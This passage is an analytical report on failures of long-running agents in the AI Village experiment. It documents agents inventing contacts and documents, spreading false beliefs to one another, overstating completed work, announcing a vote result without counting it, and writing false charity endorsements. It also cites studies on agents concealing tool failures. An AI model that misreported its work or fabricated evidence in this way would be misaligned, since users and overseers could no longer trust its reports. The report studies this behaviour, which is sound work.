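# Failures of long-running agents in the AI Village experiment

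## What is the AI Village, and what kind of evidence does it give?

The AI Village is an experiment in which AI models from several companies each get a computer, an internet connection and access to a group chat. They work together for days or weeks towards an open-ended goal, such as raising money for charity or organising an event. It has run every weekday since April 2025, and anyone can watch. The agents have collected real donations and brought people to a park. They have also invented a list of 93 contacts, reported work they had not done, and spent days stuck on ordinary web pages.

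AI Digest, a project of the American charity Sage that makes explainers and demonstrations of current AI, runs the Village. The idea came in large part from Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, who pitched it to Sage in August 2024 and later pledged $100,000 towards it. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* (2025), he originally proposed livestreaming 100 agents, each with its own computer and goal, a much larger project than Sage built. Kokotajlo's *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025) calls the project a "qualitative benchmark". Unlike ordinary benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, which supply problems of a manageable size, the Village requires agents to break their goals into manageable problems themselves.

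The Village started with four agents running for about two hours a day: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and o1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI. AI Digest's timeline shows the running time rising to three hours in July 2025 and four in October. There were 11 agents at the start of 2026 and 22 that July. By August 2026, 27 agents were running eight hours a day, according to *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026). Christine Kozobarich follows the Village as an outside observer, though she has written a guest post for AI Digest. Older models mostly stay when newer ones join, so the 2026 Village mixes current models with some more than a year old.

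### One turn of the loop

In this report, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. The models are the same ones that people use through ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. A scaffold turns them into agents. It is the software that builds the model's prompts, carries out its actions and stores its memory. *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026) describes a single turn of this loop.

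The scaffold first puts together a prompt. It opens with some basic text from AI Digest's staff about the agent's situation, its tools and the current goal. Next comes the agent's memory file, which is the set of notes it has written to itself. Last comes the recent past: new messages in the group chat, the agent's own latest actions, and the thoughts it wrote down as it took them. The model answers in a fixed format that picks one tool from a menu, for example a click at certain coordinates, some typing, or a message to the chat. The Village server carries out the action, takes a screenshot, and sends the model a new prompt with the screenshot in it. Then the cycle repeats. (DeepSeek-V3.2, which cannot process images, works through typed commands instead.)

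An agent that clicks slightly to the left of a button gets back a screenshot showing no change, and has to work out from it what went wrong.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text and images at once, called its context window, and a few hours of activity would fill it. So every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to consolidate. The agent writes down whatever it wants to keep, the scaffold adds this to the end of the memory file, and a new session begins with the updated file. When the file itself gets too long, the agent has to rewrite it in a shorter form. Staff encourage it to keep as much as it can and don't allow absurdly short rewrites. Memory files carry over from one goal to the next.

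Agents do forget things this way. Binksmith mentions that an agent will sometimes forget that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again. Agents can look for lost information with a search tool, which lets them ask another model about a range of dates. That model sees the full chat transcript for the period, but an agent has to notice that something is missing before it will search.

Kozobarich points to a second problem, which is harder to spot. Summaries tend to keep a conclusion and lose the doubt about it. Suppose an agent planning an event writes in its memory file, "Asked the café about Saturday. Probably free, unconfirmed." Some sessions later, the file is shortened and the note becomes "Venue: café, Saturday." The email exchange is no longer in the next session's prompt, so the agent may well announce the address. Kozobarich observes that agents often catch such slips within a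 session because they can check their action logs. After several rounds of summary, only the conclusion is left, and the agent takes it as given.

### The goals of 2025

Between April and December 2025 AI Digest set 16 goals and ran 19 models on them, according to Tekofsky (2026), in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* Each goal took between 20 and 80 hours of running time. These are the ones with the clearest results:

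| Goal | Began | Result | Viewers in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise money for a charity of the agents' choice | April | $1,984 ($1,481 for Helen Keller International, $503 for the Malaria Consortium) | Yes |
| Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person | May | 23 people at Dolores Park, San Francisco | Yes |
| Run competing merchandise stores | June | 44 orders, $979 in revenue, $255 in profit | For part of it |
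| Design and run an experiment on human subjects | September | 39 of the 126 participants needed, and no control condition | No |
| Reduce global poverty | October | A website that checks which benefits a person may qualify for | No |
| Create a popular daily puzzle game | November | A clone of the word game Connections | No |
| Write a Substack newsletter | Late 2025 | 98 subscribers in a week for the most popular one | No |
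| Play a chess tournament | Late 2025 | The only checkmates came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program | No |

AI Digest has published two sets of merchandise figures. Tekofsky's review gives $200 in sales. The staff message that closed the contest, in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025), lists figures for each store, which add up to those in the table. The $200 is closer to the profit than to the sales.

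That staff message is also a useful check on the Village's public timeline, whose summaries Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. The timeline's account of the contest, AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, puts Claude Opus 4 at 40 orders on the last day and o3 at zero, and reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro never managed to list a product. The staff checked the store accounts and found 24 orders for Claude Opus 4, eight for o3 and four for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one of these errors began with an agent, since o3 put its own total at zero and the summary repeated it. The timeline is useful for finding out what happened when, but a number that appears only there may be wrong.

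### People in the chat

At first anyone watching could type into the group chat, so the early results were partly the work of viewers, who both helped and hindered the agents. During the charity goal, viewers asked for Warsaw itineraries, games and maths tutoring in Spanish, and the agents tended to comply. In the merchandise contest, according to the timeline, viewers solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. One viewer worked out that Claude Opus 4 had been unable to create a store for over 75 minutes because the name was too long. Others gave the agents false news of a boom in squirrel merchandise, and two agents turned to squirrel designs. In Binksmith's words, this generation of agents "needed hand-holding to get anywhere".

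AI Digest closed the chat to viewers in summer 2025, but its own pages give different dates. Tekofsky places the closure midway through the merchandise contest, which ran from 26 June to 16 July, while Binksmith says viewers were in the chat until August. Both could be right, since staff reopened the chat on 16 July for a break between goals.

Some human influence remained afterwards. Viewers were often the audience and customers for the agents' work. Staff still send a message to start each goal and perhaps one to four more in a week, and since a run of unwanted emails, the agents have also needed staff approval to contact strangers. Some outsiders were also interested in the agents because they were AIs. When the agents asked to hold their event at Lighthaven, a conference venue popular with people who work on AI safety, it declined, largely because an AI-run event there would have felt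 "more fake" than one at a mainstream venue, according to a comment under Kokotajlo's pitch. Other people presumably said yes to the agents because of the same closeness to AI that made Lighthaven decline, so the 2025 successes are a weak guide to how agents would do among people with no interest in them.

### What one run can establish

Tekofsky calls the events of the Village "existence proofs", cases which show that a behaviour can happen but not how often or why. This works better for successes than for failures. If agents raise $1,984, we know that agents with that much help can do so. An agent's failure to list a T-shirt for two weeks doesn't show that the model is incapable of the task, because another copy might have done it in an hour. It shows only that the agent can fail in that way.

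The Village normally runs one instance of each model, with one memory file that carries over between sessions. Tekofsky gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which kept noting interface errors in its memory during the merchandise contest, so it began each new session expecting the next misclick to be a system bug too. Without a fresh instance of Gemini for comparison, we can't tell whether this behavior came from the model itself or from what happened to be in its notes.

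The agents also affect one another, so one agent may have a poor week because of something another did. When o3 made up the 93-person contact list, every agent lost more than eight hours to it, and Gemini's complaints about broken interfaces led others to doubt their own computers. The Village also emphasizes graphical interfaces, whose windows and buttons an agent has to operate from screenshots. Early 2025 models were particularly weak at this, and some would probably have done better with text commands alone.

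Village data alone also can't establish how much of the agents' improvement over time came from better models. Tekofsky reports that late 2025 models did far better than early ones, and that GPT-5.2 didn't share o3's habit of inventing resources such as a phone or a budget. The difference is large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. But the goals, running hours, instructions and mix of agents all changed over the same months, and AI Digest had removed some of the worst performers, including o3. Newer models also started without months of old notes.

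AI Digest has made two checks on its setup. For the first, staff added a second Claude Opus 4.5 and ran it for four months in a different scaffold, built on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. They noticed no major difference in competence, and Binksmith concludes that the Village scaffold is unlikely to hold models back by much compared with the best general-purpose alternatives. This is somewhat reassuring, but staff compared the two by eye, with only one copy in each scaffold, and the model dates from the end of 2025, after the spring 2025 agents behind many of the best-known failures. In a later comment on his pitch, Kokotajlo had worried that the Village might be "systematically underestimating AI capabilities" because of the scaffold, because nobody had trained the models to use it, and because the agents get in each other's way. The check addresses the concern about the scaffold but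 provides little evidence about the effect of agents interfering with each other.

In the second check, AI Digest gave a few of the Village's goals to a single agent working alone, and Tekofsky writes that the lone agents were typically about as effective as the whole Village. If that holds up, the group as a whole neither helps nor hurts very much, which is a little surprising given those eight lost hours. The gains and losses may cancel out. One gain came in the week when agents competed to complete as many games as they could, when those that copied others' choices from the chat scored higher than they would have alone. When AI Digest reran the goal without shared information, agents stuck with the first game they landed on. Tekofsky gives no scores or number of runs for the single-agent checks, so they are weak evidence.

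### The Village as an open-world evaluation

Other researchers have a name for this kind of study. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, use "open-world evaluation" for a long, messy, real-world task that researchers judge by reading closely through a few runs, where a benchmark would score hundreds of tasks automatically. They classify studies along five dimensions: how open the setting is to live users and services, how long and complex the task is, how few tasks there are, whether humans may step in when an agent hits an incidental obstacle, and whether the assessment rests on the agents' logs or on a single score. No one dimension decides the matter. The Village is one of ten examples they describe. (Tekofsky is among the paper's authors, so this is not an entirely outside view.)

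Their entry for the Village lists the human role as "setup-only". That understates human involvement during the months when viewers solved CAPTCHAs, and slightly understates it even now, given the weekly steering messages.

The paper makes fairly modest claims for such studies. They can show what an agent is able to do under favourable conditions, which gives early warning of abilities that may soon be common, and they can uncover behaviour that a pass-or-fail score would miss. In the paper's own trial, an agent got an iPhone app into Apple's App Store, and the researchers learned only from the logs that it had given Apple a made-up phone number. But a single success is weak evidence of how an agent would do on a typical attempt. The studies also can't cleanly rank models, because two runs of the same agent can differ more than two different agents do. These limits apply to some of AI Digest's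 claims. Claude Opus 4.5 finished 15 chess matches to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's eight, and Tekofsky takes this, along with a similar gap in another goal, as evidence that Opus 4.5 works at nearly double the pace. She may be right, but two goals with one copy of each model are weak evidence for a ratio.

One remedy Kapoor and colleagues recommend is publishing the logs, so that outsiders can check the experimenters' claims and look for things they missed. In June 2026 AI Digest opened more than a year of agent transcripts to researchers through the data-sharing site HuggingFace. Binksmith admits that by then the agents were producing far more than the staff could read. The published stories are therefore a selection, which probably favours memorable events. Researchers could use the transcripts to count how often some of these events happened, though the counts would still come from a single run.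 One question Binksmith suggests is which agents over-report success the most. In late 2026 AI Digest was offering grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to people willing to study the data.

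## Why did the agents invent contacts and documents, and why did the others believe them?

In the simplest case, during the charity fundraiser of spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to email the donors a thank-you, because donors who get one are more likely to give again. It opened Gmail, wrote the message, and made up an address to send it to. As Tekofsky tells it, the agent never considered whether it could do this task. A human had to point out that the address wasn't real and that debugging would not get the email through.

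This is usually called hallucination, which means that a model produces a false statement as if it were fact. The term doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive. A language model can always fill the address field of an email form with text that looks like an address. The agents kept inventing contacts after the fundraiser. In autumn 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists within two weeks. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that the agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

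A made-up address mostly wastes the time of the agent that made it up. What the agents invented during the next goal did far more harm, because other agents built on it.

### The list of 93 people

In May 2025 the agents set out to write a story called "Resonance" and celebrate it in person with 100 people. OpenAI's o3 took charge of finding a venue and began by assuming a budget that didn't exist. According to AI Village's own account, *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, o3 emailed one venue in 26 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed three and began negotiating with one before learning that it cost $7,500.

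After a library in Oakland didn't answer the agents' emails, Claude Opus 4 concluded that somebody would have to call. None of the agents could speak or hear. Opus 4 realised this and Sonnet asked the staff to make the call, but o3 insisted that it had a phone and the team could rely on it. A viewer offered to call instead, then noticed that the library took bookings online. Staff eventually told the agents to stop looking for a venue and pick a park.

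Then o3 came up with a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The team now had a file with the right name and nothing in it, which is also what a lost list would look like. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contents. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, the timeline's page on this goal, has o3 reporting checksums (digital fingerprints of files) for files that weren't there. (The two accounts disagree on dates. In the timeline the search is already under way a week before the agents settle on a park.)

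Opus 4 eventually "rebuilt" the list from its own mailbox, ending up with the other agents and the Village's helpdesk. Sonnet's version added three venues Sonnet had written to, and o3 added some San Francisco media outlets.

Viewers repeatedly told the agents that the file had never existed. Five days before the event, a staff member told them so "categorically", adding that one of them had probably hallucinated it and the rest had copied it into their memories. The story seems to have changed by then, because he was addressing a belief that the sign-up form had collected responses and lost them. The agents eventually gave up, and two days before the event Opus 4 opened the actual form and found eight real replies.

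### From placeholder to fact

Tekofsky proposes that o3's inventions come from what she calls "placeholder expansion". In her account, when o3 can't find a piece of data it needs, it fills the gap with a plausible stand-in, much as a programmer types a dummy name into a form to test it. At this point o3 may well treat the value as fake. Later, when o3 shortens its memory file, it drops the remark that the value was made up, as happened with the doubt about the café booking in the earlier example. From then on, o3 passes the value on to the other agents as fact.

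The evidence for the first step is fairly good. Staff gave o3 an empty memory file and asked it to open a Twitter account. When it got stuck, it proposed an invented handle and password. When staff asked it to build a personal website, again with an empty memory file, it made up a person called Alex Doe. Old notes can't explain what o3 did in these two trials, because it had none. While Tekofsky was writing her article, o3 also noted in its memory that it had created "synthetic" data after failing to find real data.

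Her comparison with other models is much weaker. Tekofsky writes that AI Digest checked how often o3 invents placeholders and then forgets that they are fake, relative to the other agents, and that the answer was "a lot". She gives no counts and doesn't explain how staff decided that an agent had forgotten something. She also writes that none of the other agents have this habit, which seems to conflict with the invented email addresses unless she defines the habit quite narrowly. o3 was not the only OpenAI model to make things up. On its first day in the Village, o4-mini announced that the story draft ran to about 4,500 words, though according to the timeline it had never opened the draft. o3 probably did this more than the others, but nobody has published how much more.

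The second step, in which the label is lost, is a guess about what "most likely" happens. It may not apply to the mailing list, which, according to AI Village's account, o3 invented "for no apparent reason". In a 2026 case, however, staff looked at a memory file from before consolidation. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro had noticed that the Village's agents were mostly talking to themselves on social networks for AI agents, and had listed some threads to skip. When it compressed its memory, it replaced this reason with a much more alarming one, that it must avoid the threads to prevent "context collapse within the simulation".

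*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested this kind of rewriting with two software products that turn conversations into stored facts for agents. If a user mentions in passing that Alice was promoted to administrator, the product stores a flat statement that Alice has administrator clearance. Both products did this in all ten test cases, while a simple store that kept the original wording never did. Kwon then had five models decide whether to grant Alice's requests for access when her true clearance was lower than administrator. Given the flat statement, every model granted requests it should have refused. When the note said only that Alice was "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models granted none of these requests and the other three granted far fewer.

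Tekofsky's explanation depends on this sensitivity to wording. However, Kwon's tests were small and artificial, and they didn't include o3. Separate software did the rewriting in the tests, whereas Village agents shorten their own notes. The most effective remedy was a second source. When three of the models could also check a staff directory, they granted nothing they shouldn't have. The agents looking for 93 lost contacts had a similar second source in the sign-up form.

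### Early mistakes in other long runs

If this account is right, agents that go wrong early should often fail to notice, and their first mistake should lead to more. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 2,518 runs of agents doing programming, computer tasks in a text terminal, and scientific data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. In 69.5% of the runs with such a mistake, the agent never recovered, and in 38.5% it never noticed. In programming, the next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work, the rates were 5% and 58%.

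Agents that noticed a mistake usually did so because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. Programming agents overlooked most of their mistakes and still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests exposed the errors. The Village gave its agents few such tests. A search comes back empty whether the file never existed or the agent looked in the wrong folder, so each failed search gave the agents a reason to look somewhere else.

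In the study, two steps in a row could go wrong because that stretch of the task was difficult, without the first error causing the second. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point. The study also looked at lone agents working for around 30 steps on average, while the mailing list stayed in several agents' memories for days. The study therefore makes it more plausible that an early invention would go uncorrected, but it can't show whether o3's notes lost their labels.

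### How one claim became everyone's

Three other agents joined the search, which Tekofsky attributes to "sycophantic agreement", meaning that agents go along with a colleague's claim when they should check it. According to AI Digest's *o3*, a profile page with statistics on the model, other agents agreed to 96% of the 192 requests that o3 made of them. o3 itself agreed to all 51 requests it received, so the agents seem to have agreed to nearly everything rather than deferring to o3 in particular. o3 stood out because it made far more requests than it received and kept putting itself in charge.

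Once the others had agreed, they wrote the claim down. The next day, four memory files mentioned a lost mailing list, and the group chat was full of messages about finding it. Each agent would have seen this as confirmation from three others, although they were all repeating o3's claim. Kozobarich observes that when several agents in the Village reach the same interpretation, their agreement starts to feel like evidence.

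The agents could resist o3 when they were able to check its claims by counting. During the same goal, viewers pushed for a public vote on whether o3 should stay on as leader. o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking the votes. Sonnet looked at them and found that nine of the 13 were against o3, which then stepped down.

Agreeableness doesn't fully explain this either, since plenty of true information didn't spread among the agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed all the agents a picture for the story, and they ignored it. According to AI Village's account, staff don't know why some things enter the agents' collective memory and others don't. The agents may have taken up o3's list because it came with a task, unlike the picture.

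Experiments have since reproduced parts of this. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, put factual questions to 13 models, first alone and then after a discussion in which other agents argued for a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the four agents that hunted for the list, abandoned 40% of the answers it had got right alone, and Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 15%. The researchers also had models summarise the discussion as a short memory and answer again from that. Gemini's figure fell to 34% and GPT-5's from 27% to 3%, so summarising doesn't always strengthen a false belief.

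In that experiment the whole group pushed the falsehood, whereas in the Village it had a single source. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a set-up closer to the Village's. One agent had instructions to promote a made-up claim to five ordinary agents, which could exchange messages, keep private memories and search a simulated web. Any agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which others could then find. Before any discussion, the models accepted at most 9% of the claims. After ten rounds, average acceptance was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and over 90% for some open models. Acceptance stayed high even when the ordinary agents published nothing, so their articles can't have been the main cause. Hearing a claim repeatedly from one agent may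 be enough to make others accept it.

This test is harsher than the Village in that Yu and colleagues told their source to deceive, while nobody told o3 to. But the models they tested had more excuse for believing the claim, because the simulated web held no record that could settle whether it was true. The Village's agents could open their own sign-up form.

### When humans corrected the agents

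Kozobarich reports that agents usually accept correction from humans, but may resist when it contradicts what the group has written down. In one incident, the agents hallucinated a document and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them it had never existed, they took this as gaslighting. They treated their logs, which recorded a long search and a discussion of whether the document was real, as support for their side, but the logs were evidence only that the search had taken place. Kozobarich doesn't name the document. It may have been the mailing list, but a one-day search doesn't match the four days that AI Village reports.

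The incident became part of the Village's history. A copy of Claude Opus 4.5 later wrote approvingly in one document that the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". Any agent that reads that document for background will get the false impression that the staff denied something real.

Records don't always settle a dispute, however. In a later game, agents secretly drew lots each day to decide who would sabotage the group's work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having revealed anything. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet stuck to its denial, other agents began to doubt the logs, and the agent that had first spotted the confession apologised for "amplifying unverified information". In both incidents, the group settled on whichever version its members kept repeating.

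Corrections work better when every agent receives them. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, acceptance of the claim fell from 84% to 57% when they added refuting articles to the simulated web, and to 28% when they sent a correction to each agent. When they withdrew the deceiving agent halfway through trials with two small open models, acceptance five rounds later had changed by less than one percentage point.

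### After o3

AI Digest removed o3 at the end of November 2025, after it had repeatedly spread false information for months. Going by Yu and colleagues' result, this would have stopped new inventions but left the old ones in the other agents' notes. As of February 2026, GPT-5.2 had a cleaner but short record. It arrived after o3 had left, so it had never had to decide whether to believe o3.

Newer agents could still share a false belief, even when none of them had invented anything. In spring 2026 a group of them raised money for Doctors Without Borders and tried to beat the previous year's total, which they thought was $232. On 10 April *FINAL COUNTDOWN* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), a post from Gemini 3.1 Pro's account on the blogging site DEV Community, announced that they had "officially" done so with $235. The previous year's total was actually $1,984. As the account later explained in *We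 Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, the agents had seen the lower number on one agent's page. They mistook it for the whole Village's total and, according to the timeline, believed it for weeks, although AI Digest's website had shown the correct total since 2025.

A few days after that post, staff told the agents the real figure. The agents accepted it at once, and Gemini rewrote its public appeal around a target of more than $2,000. This may be partly because the models had improved. The correction was also easier to accept than the one in June 2025, because it replaced a wrong number with a correct one they could look up. In June, they had to accept that something they all remembered had never existed.

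A case from August 2026 is closer to the old pattern. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by the viewer floomf2653, reconstructs it from the Village's recordings, and nobody else appears to have checked the reconstruction. Claude Opus 4.6 owed a loan of play money on a prediction market, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed on a message asking Opus 4.6 to send its whole balance to the lender. That afternoon GLM-5.2, an agent assigned to look after the others' well-being, described such requests as a coordinated "pressure campaign", and the description went into the agents' memories. The next day Opus 4.5 came across its own message. The message no longer fitted what the agents believed had happened, so Opus 4.5 concluded that somebody had impersonated it. GLM-5.2 agreed and counted the supposed impersonation as further proof of the campaign.

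## How accurately did the agents report their own work?

An agent's prompt includes its latest actions, so it should describe its own work more accurately than it describes a colleague's mailing list. The agents still often misreported their work, usually in their own favour.

In July 2025, staff asked the agents to design a benchmark for open-ended goals and test themselves on it. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed over 50 tests but, according to Tekofsky, had done only a fraction of them. It kept writing descriptions of documents instead of doing the work, and making web pages with no working functions. It made a superficial attempt to test one of these pages, gave up, and reported success along with several features that didn't exist. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had programmed a controller for wheeled robots, though it had no robot and had run no tests.

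A few weeks later the agents competed to complete as many games as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at Mahjong, a tile-matching game, though Tekofsky writes that it never matched a single piece. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the summary in AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025), credited it with finishing the game and probably winning the contest. The human verdict on the week, from Binksmith, in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, was "a grand total of zero games won". (Tekofsky's later review allows Opus 4 one "skillful" win, so even the staff didn't all count the same way.)

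Other false reports described work that nobody had attempted. During the merchandise contest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up pages for its store on Instagram and Google. A fan wrote to say that none of this had happened. The day after the event in Dolores Park, staff asked the four agents how they had organised it, and three of them made up so much that staff wondered how they had achieved anything. The fourth, Opus 4, gave an accurate account, though it later made the claim about the 50 tests.

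o3's invented result in the vote on its leadership was the most self-serving of these reports. Before the public vote, the agents had voted among themselves. Sonnet voted for o3 and Opus 4 against, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the vote because it was stuck in a computer session. o3 decided that it should stay by default, then claimed to have won the public vote as well.

The agents sometimes acknowledged problems or underestimated their results. In the merchandise contest, Opus 4 admitted that it had misread its dashboard and greatly overestimated its orders, while Gemini 2.5 Pro believed it had sold nothing when it had made four sales. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which overstated its results in the benchmark goal, recognised during the games week when it was making no progress.

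Kozobarich suggests that one reason for the overstatements is that open-ended goals often have no score, so agents must choose their own signs that a task is finished and often choose the wrong ones. This explanation fits the benchmark goal well, because a document that describes a test looks a lot like a completed test. It doesn't explain the vote, because o3 only had to count.

### How a refusal became an endorsement

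The best-documented case began in October 2025, when the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. Opus 4.1 had built a benefits-checking website, and the agents first tried to promote it on Reddit, which blocked them. On 28 October they switched to emailing charities and had written to more than 50 by the end of the day, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025).

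One charity, Heifer International, which works on hunger and poverty, gave the agents a real answer. Two different representatives replied to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and both refused. Kozobarich calls the refusal "likely automated", in which case it is even weaker evidence about the website.

Heifer replied only that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Opus 4.1 understood the reply, but Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal "shows they read and reviewed our tool". Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product. The agents recorded the supposed validation in memory as something to mention in all later outreach.

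The claim then grew with almost every batch of emails. Sonnet 4.5 told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested how fast the website loaded, though o3 had done that. Later it named Heifer's senior director as the tester. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the website and that one or two other charities were about to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added that Heifer saw potential for addiction recovery programmes. Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the refusal it received, but later wrote that Heifer had "validated" the tool and was "deploying globally". In the most inflated version Kozobarich found, Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90%.

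In this campaign and the next, most of the Claude agents' roughly 300 emails contained false claims. Few people read them because the agents had also invented most of the addresses.

The Village's own timeline repeats part of the claim as fact. A separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that first made the claim, wrote in the timeline's summary of the poverty goal that Heifer declined after it "had at least reviewed the screener".

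### The same drift without Heifer

Sonnet 4.5's misreading explains only part of the problem. The other agents had little reason to doubt a colleague's report, and the previous section described how readily they adopted o3's inventions. But when the agents had to promote their daily puzzle game in November, their emails gradually became inaccurate even though no colleague had given them a false endorsement to repeat.

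Tekofsky found that most of the Claude agents wrote accurately for about five to ten emails before they began to depart from the facts. Sonnet 4.5, however, opened with the false claim that it had followed the games channel Wanderbots "for years". Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations were using the game nationwide, and Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers used it as a warm-up in class. Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented testimonials from teachers and figures for how many people were playing.

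AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* reports that the game had only 25 visitors by the end, about half of whom came from the emails. Haiku's claim may have grown out of the dozens of emails it had sent to the wellness programmes of healthcare organisations. In later emails, it may have counted organisations as customers when they had only received a message.

The agents also measured the campaign's results poorly. Because none of Haiku's 60 healthcare emails had bounced, they reported that all of them had arrived and concluded that addresses beginning with "wellness@" were especially reliable. But an email can reach nobody without bouncing, and staff later concluded that most of the campaign's addresses didn't exist.

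So agents can exaggerate in this way without a colleague's mistake. The delay of five to ten emails suggests that repetition matters. An agent writing its eighth pitch can see its earlier ones, and each new pitch needs to be only slightly more impressive than the last for the exaggeration to grow. Nobody has tested this, though, for example by having an agent write the eighth email without access to the first seven.

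### Was it lying?

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and wants someone else to believe it. The most direct evidence of an agent's belief and intent would be in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts.

In November 2025 Tekofsky reported that AI Digest had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each without noticing one "smoking gun", by which she meant an agent that wrote down an intention to lie and then lied. The emails had prompted the question, but the reasoning behind them contained no such statement. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented its player numbers, its reasoning included only their purpose, "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". The figures were plainly meant to impress the reader, but whether the model registered that they were false is unclear from the note.

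AI Digest staff then did a more systematic review, covering 109,000 summaries of the agents' chains of thought. Tekofsky reported in February 2026 that they found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it. Some agents gave web addresses they knew were fake, and others reported actions they had never taken.

Sixty-four out of 109,000 is about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. Agents spend most of their time clicking, typing and scrolling, and most of those steps involve no report that could be false, so this figure isn't the rate at which they lie. The share would be higher if it counted only the moments when an agent described its work to somebody, though nobody knows how much higher.

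The staff were also reading summaries. A summary might have left out a sentence in which an agent wrote that a link was fake, or it might have made a harmless plan to use dummy data sound like a plan to deceive. Tekofsky doesn't explain how staff searched the summaries or how they decided what counted as intent.

Above all, the count excludes most of the false claims, and an agent can mislead many people without ever writing down an intention to deceive. If most of the roughly 300 emails from two campaigns contained false claims, at least 150 did, which is more than twice the number of cases in the whole review.

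Opus 4.1's memory file contained both Heifer's refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof, and the scaffold put the whole file into every prompt. So Opus 4.1 hadn't forgotten the refusal the way o3 may have forgotten that its placeholders were fake. Tekofsky's best guess is "doublethink", meaning that the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. This seems more likely than a plan to deceive, because a model can have a sentence in its prompt without using it, and a note recommending social proof is much more useful for writing a pitch than a note about a refusal. But the file doesn't rule out that Opus 4.1 noticed the contradiction and wrote the more useful version anyway.

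### A controlled test of concealed failures

The Village can't show whether this behaviour depends on months of notes and frequent conversation with other agents. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested agents that had neither. They gave 11 models 200 short tasks, such as answering a question from a file, arranged for something ordinary to go wrong in each, and compared what the agent did with what it told the user. An honest agent only had to mention the problem. GPT-5, acting as judge, counted an agent as honest if its answer, or the file it had made up, contained any hint that the material wasn't real.

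The table shows how often agents concealed the problem. In the third row, concealment also means that the agent answered from the wrong file.

| What went wrong | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 50% | 70% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | 72.5% | 75% | 75% | 76.4% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was in the same folder | 35% | 65% | 42.5% | 53.6% |
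| There was no tool for downloading the file | 30% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 72.0% |
| The file to download didn't exist | 52.5% | 60% | 0% | 60.7% |

When the file they were asked to download didn't exist, the agents wrote a fake one and presented it as the download in 45% of cases on average. In some logs, the agent recorded that it had found no value for something, such as the dose of a drug, and then gave the user a specific number with a plausible explanation.

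Guo and colleagues call this deception, but their definition requires only that the final report make failed work look successful, not that the agent intend to mislead. They propose two causes that don't involve intent: training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and a failed tool shows up only as a line of text, which the agent can treat as a minor glitch. Both would apply in the Village, where an email to an invented address fails quietly and an email with an invented endorsement doesn't fail at all.

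The wording of the task made a large difference to how often agents concealed failures. When the researchers stopped requiring fixed-format answers, such as multiple choice, from three of the models that concealed most, concealment fell by 22 to 40 percentage points. Telling the same models not to guess and to report anything unusual cut it from 64–83% to 25–50%. So part of the problem is that agents treat filling in the answer as the job, and an instruction can partly correct this.

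### Differences between models

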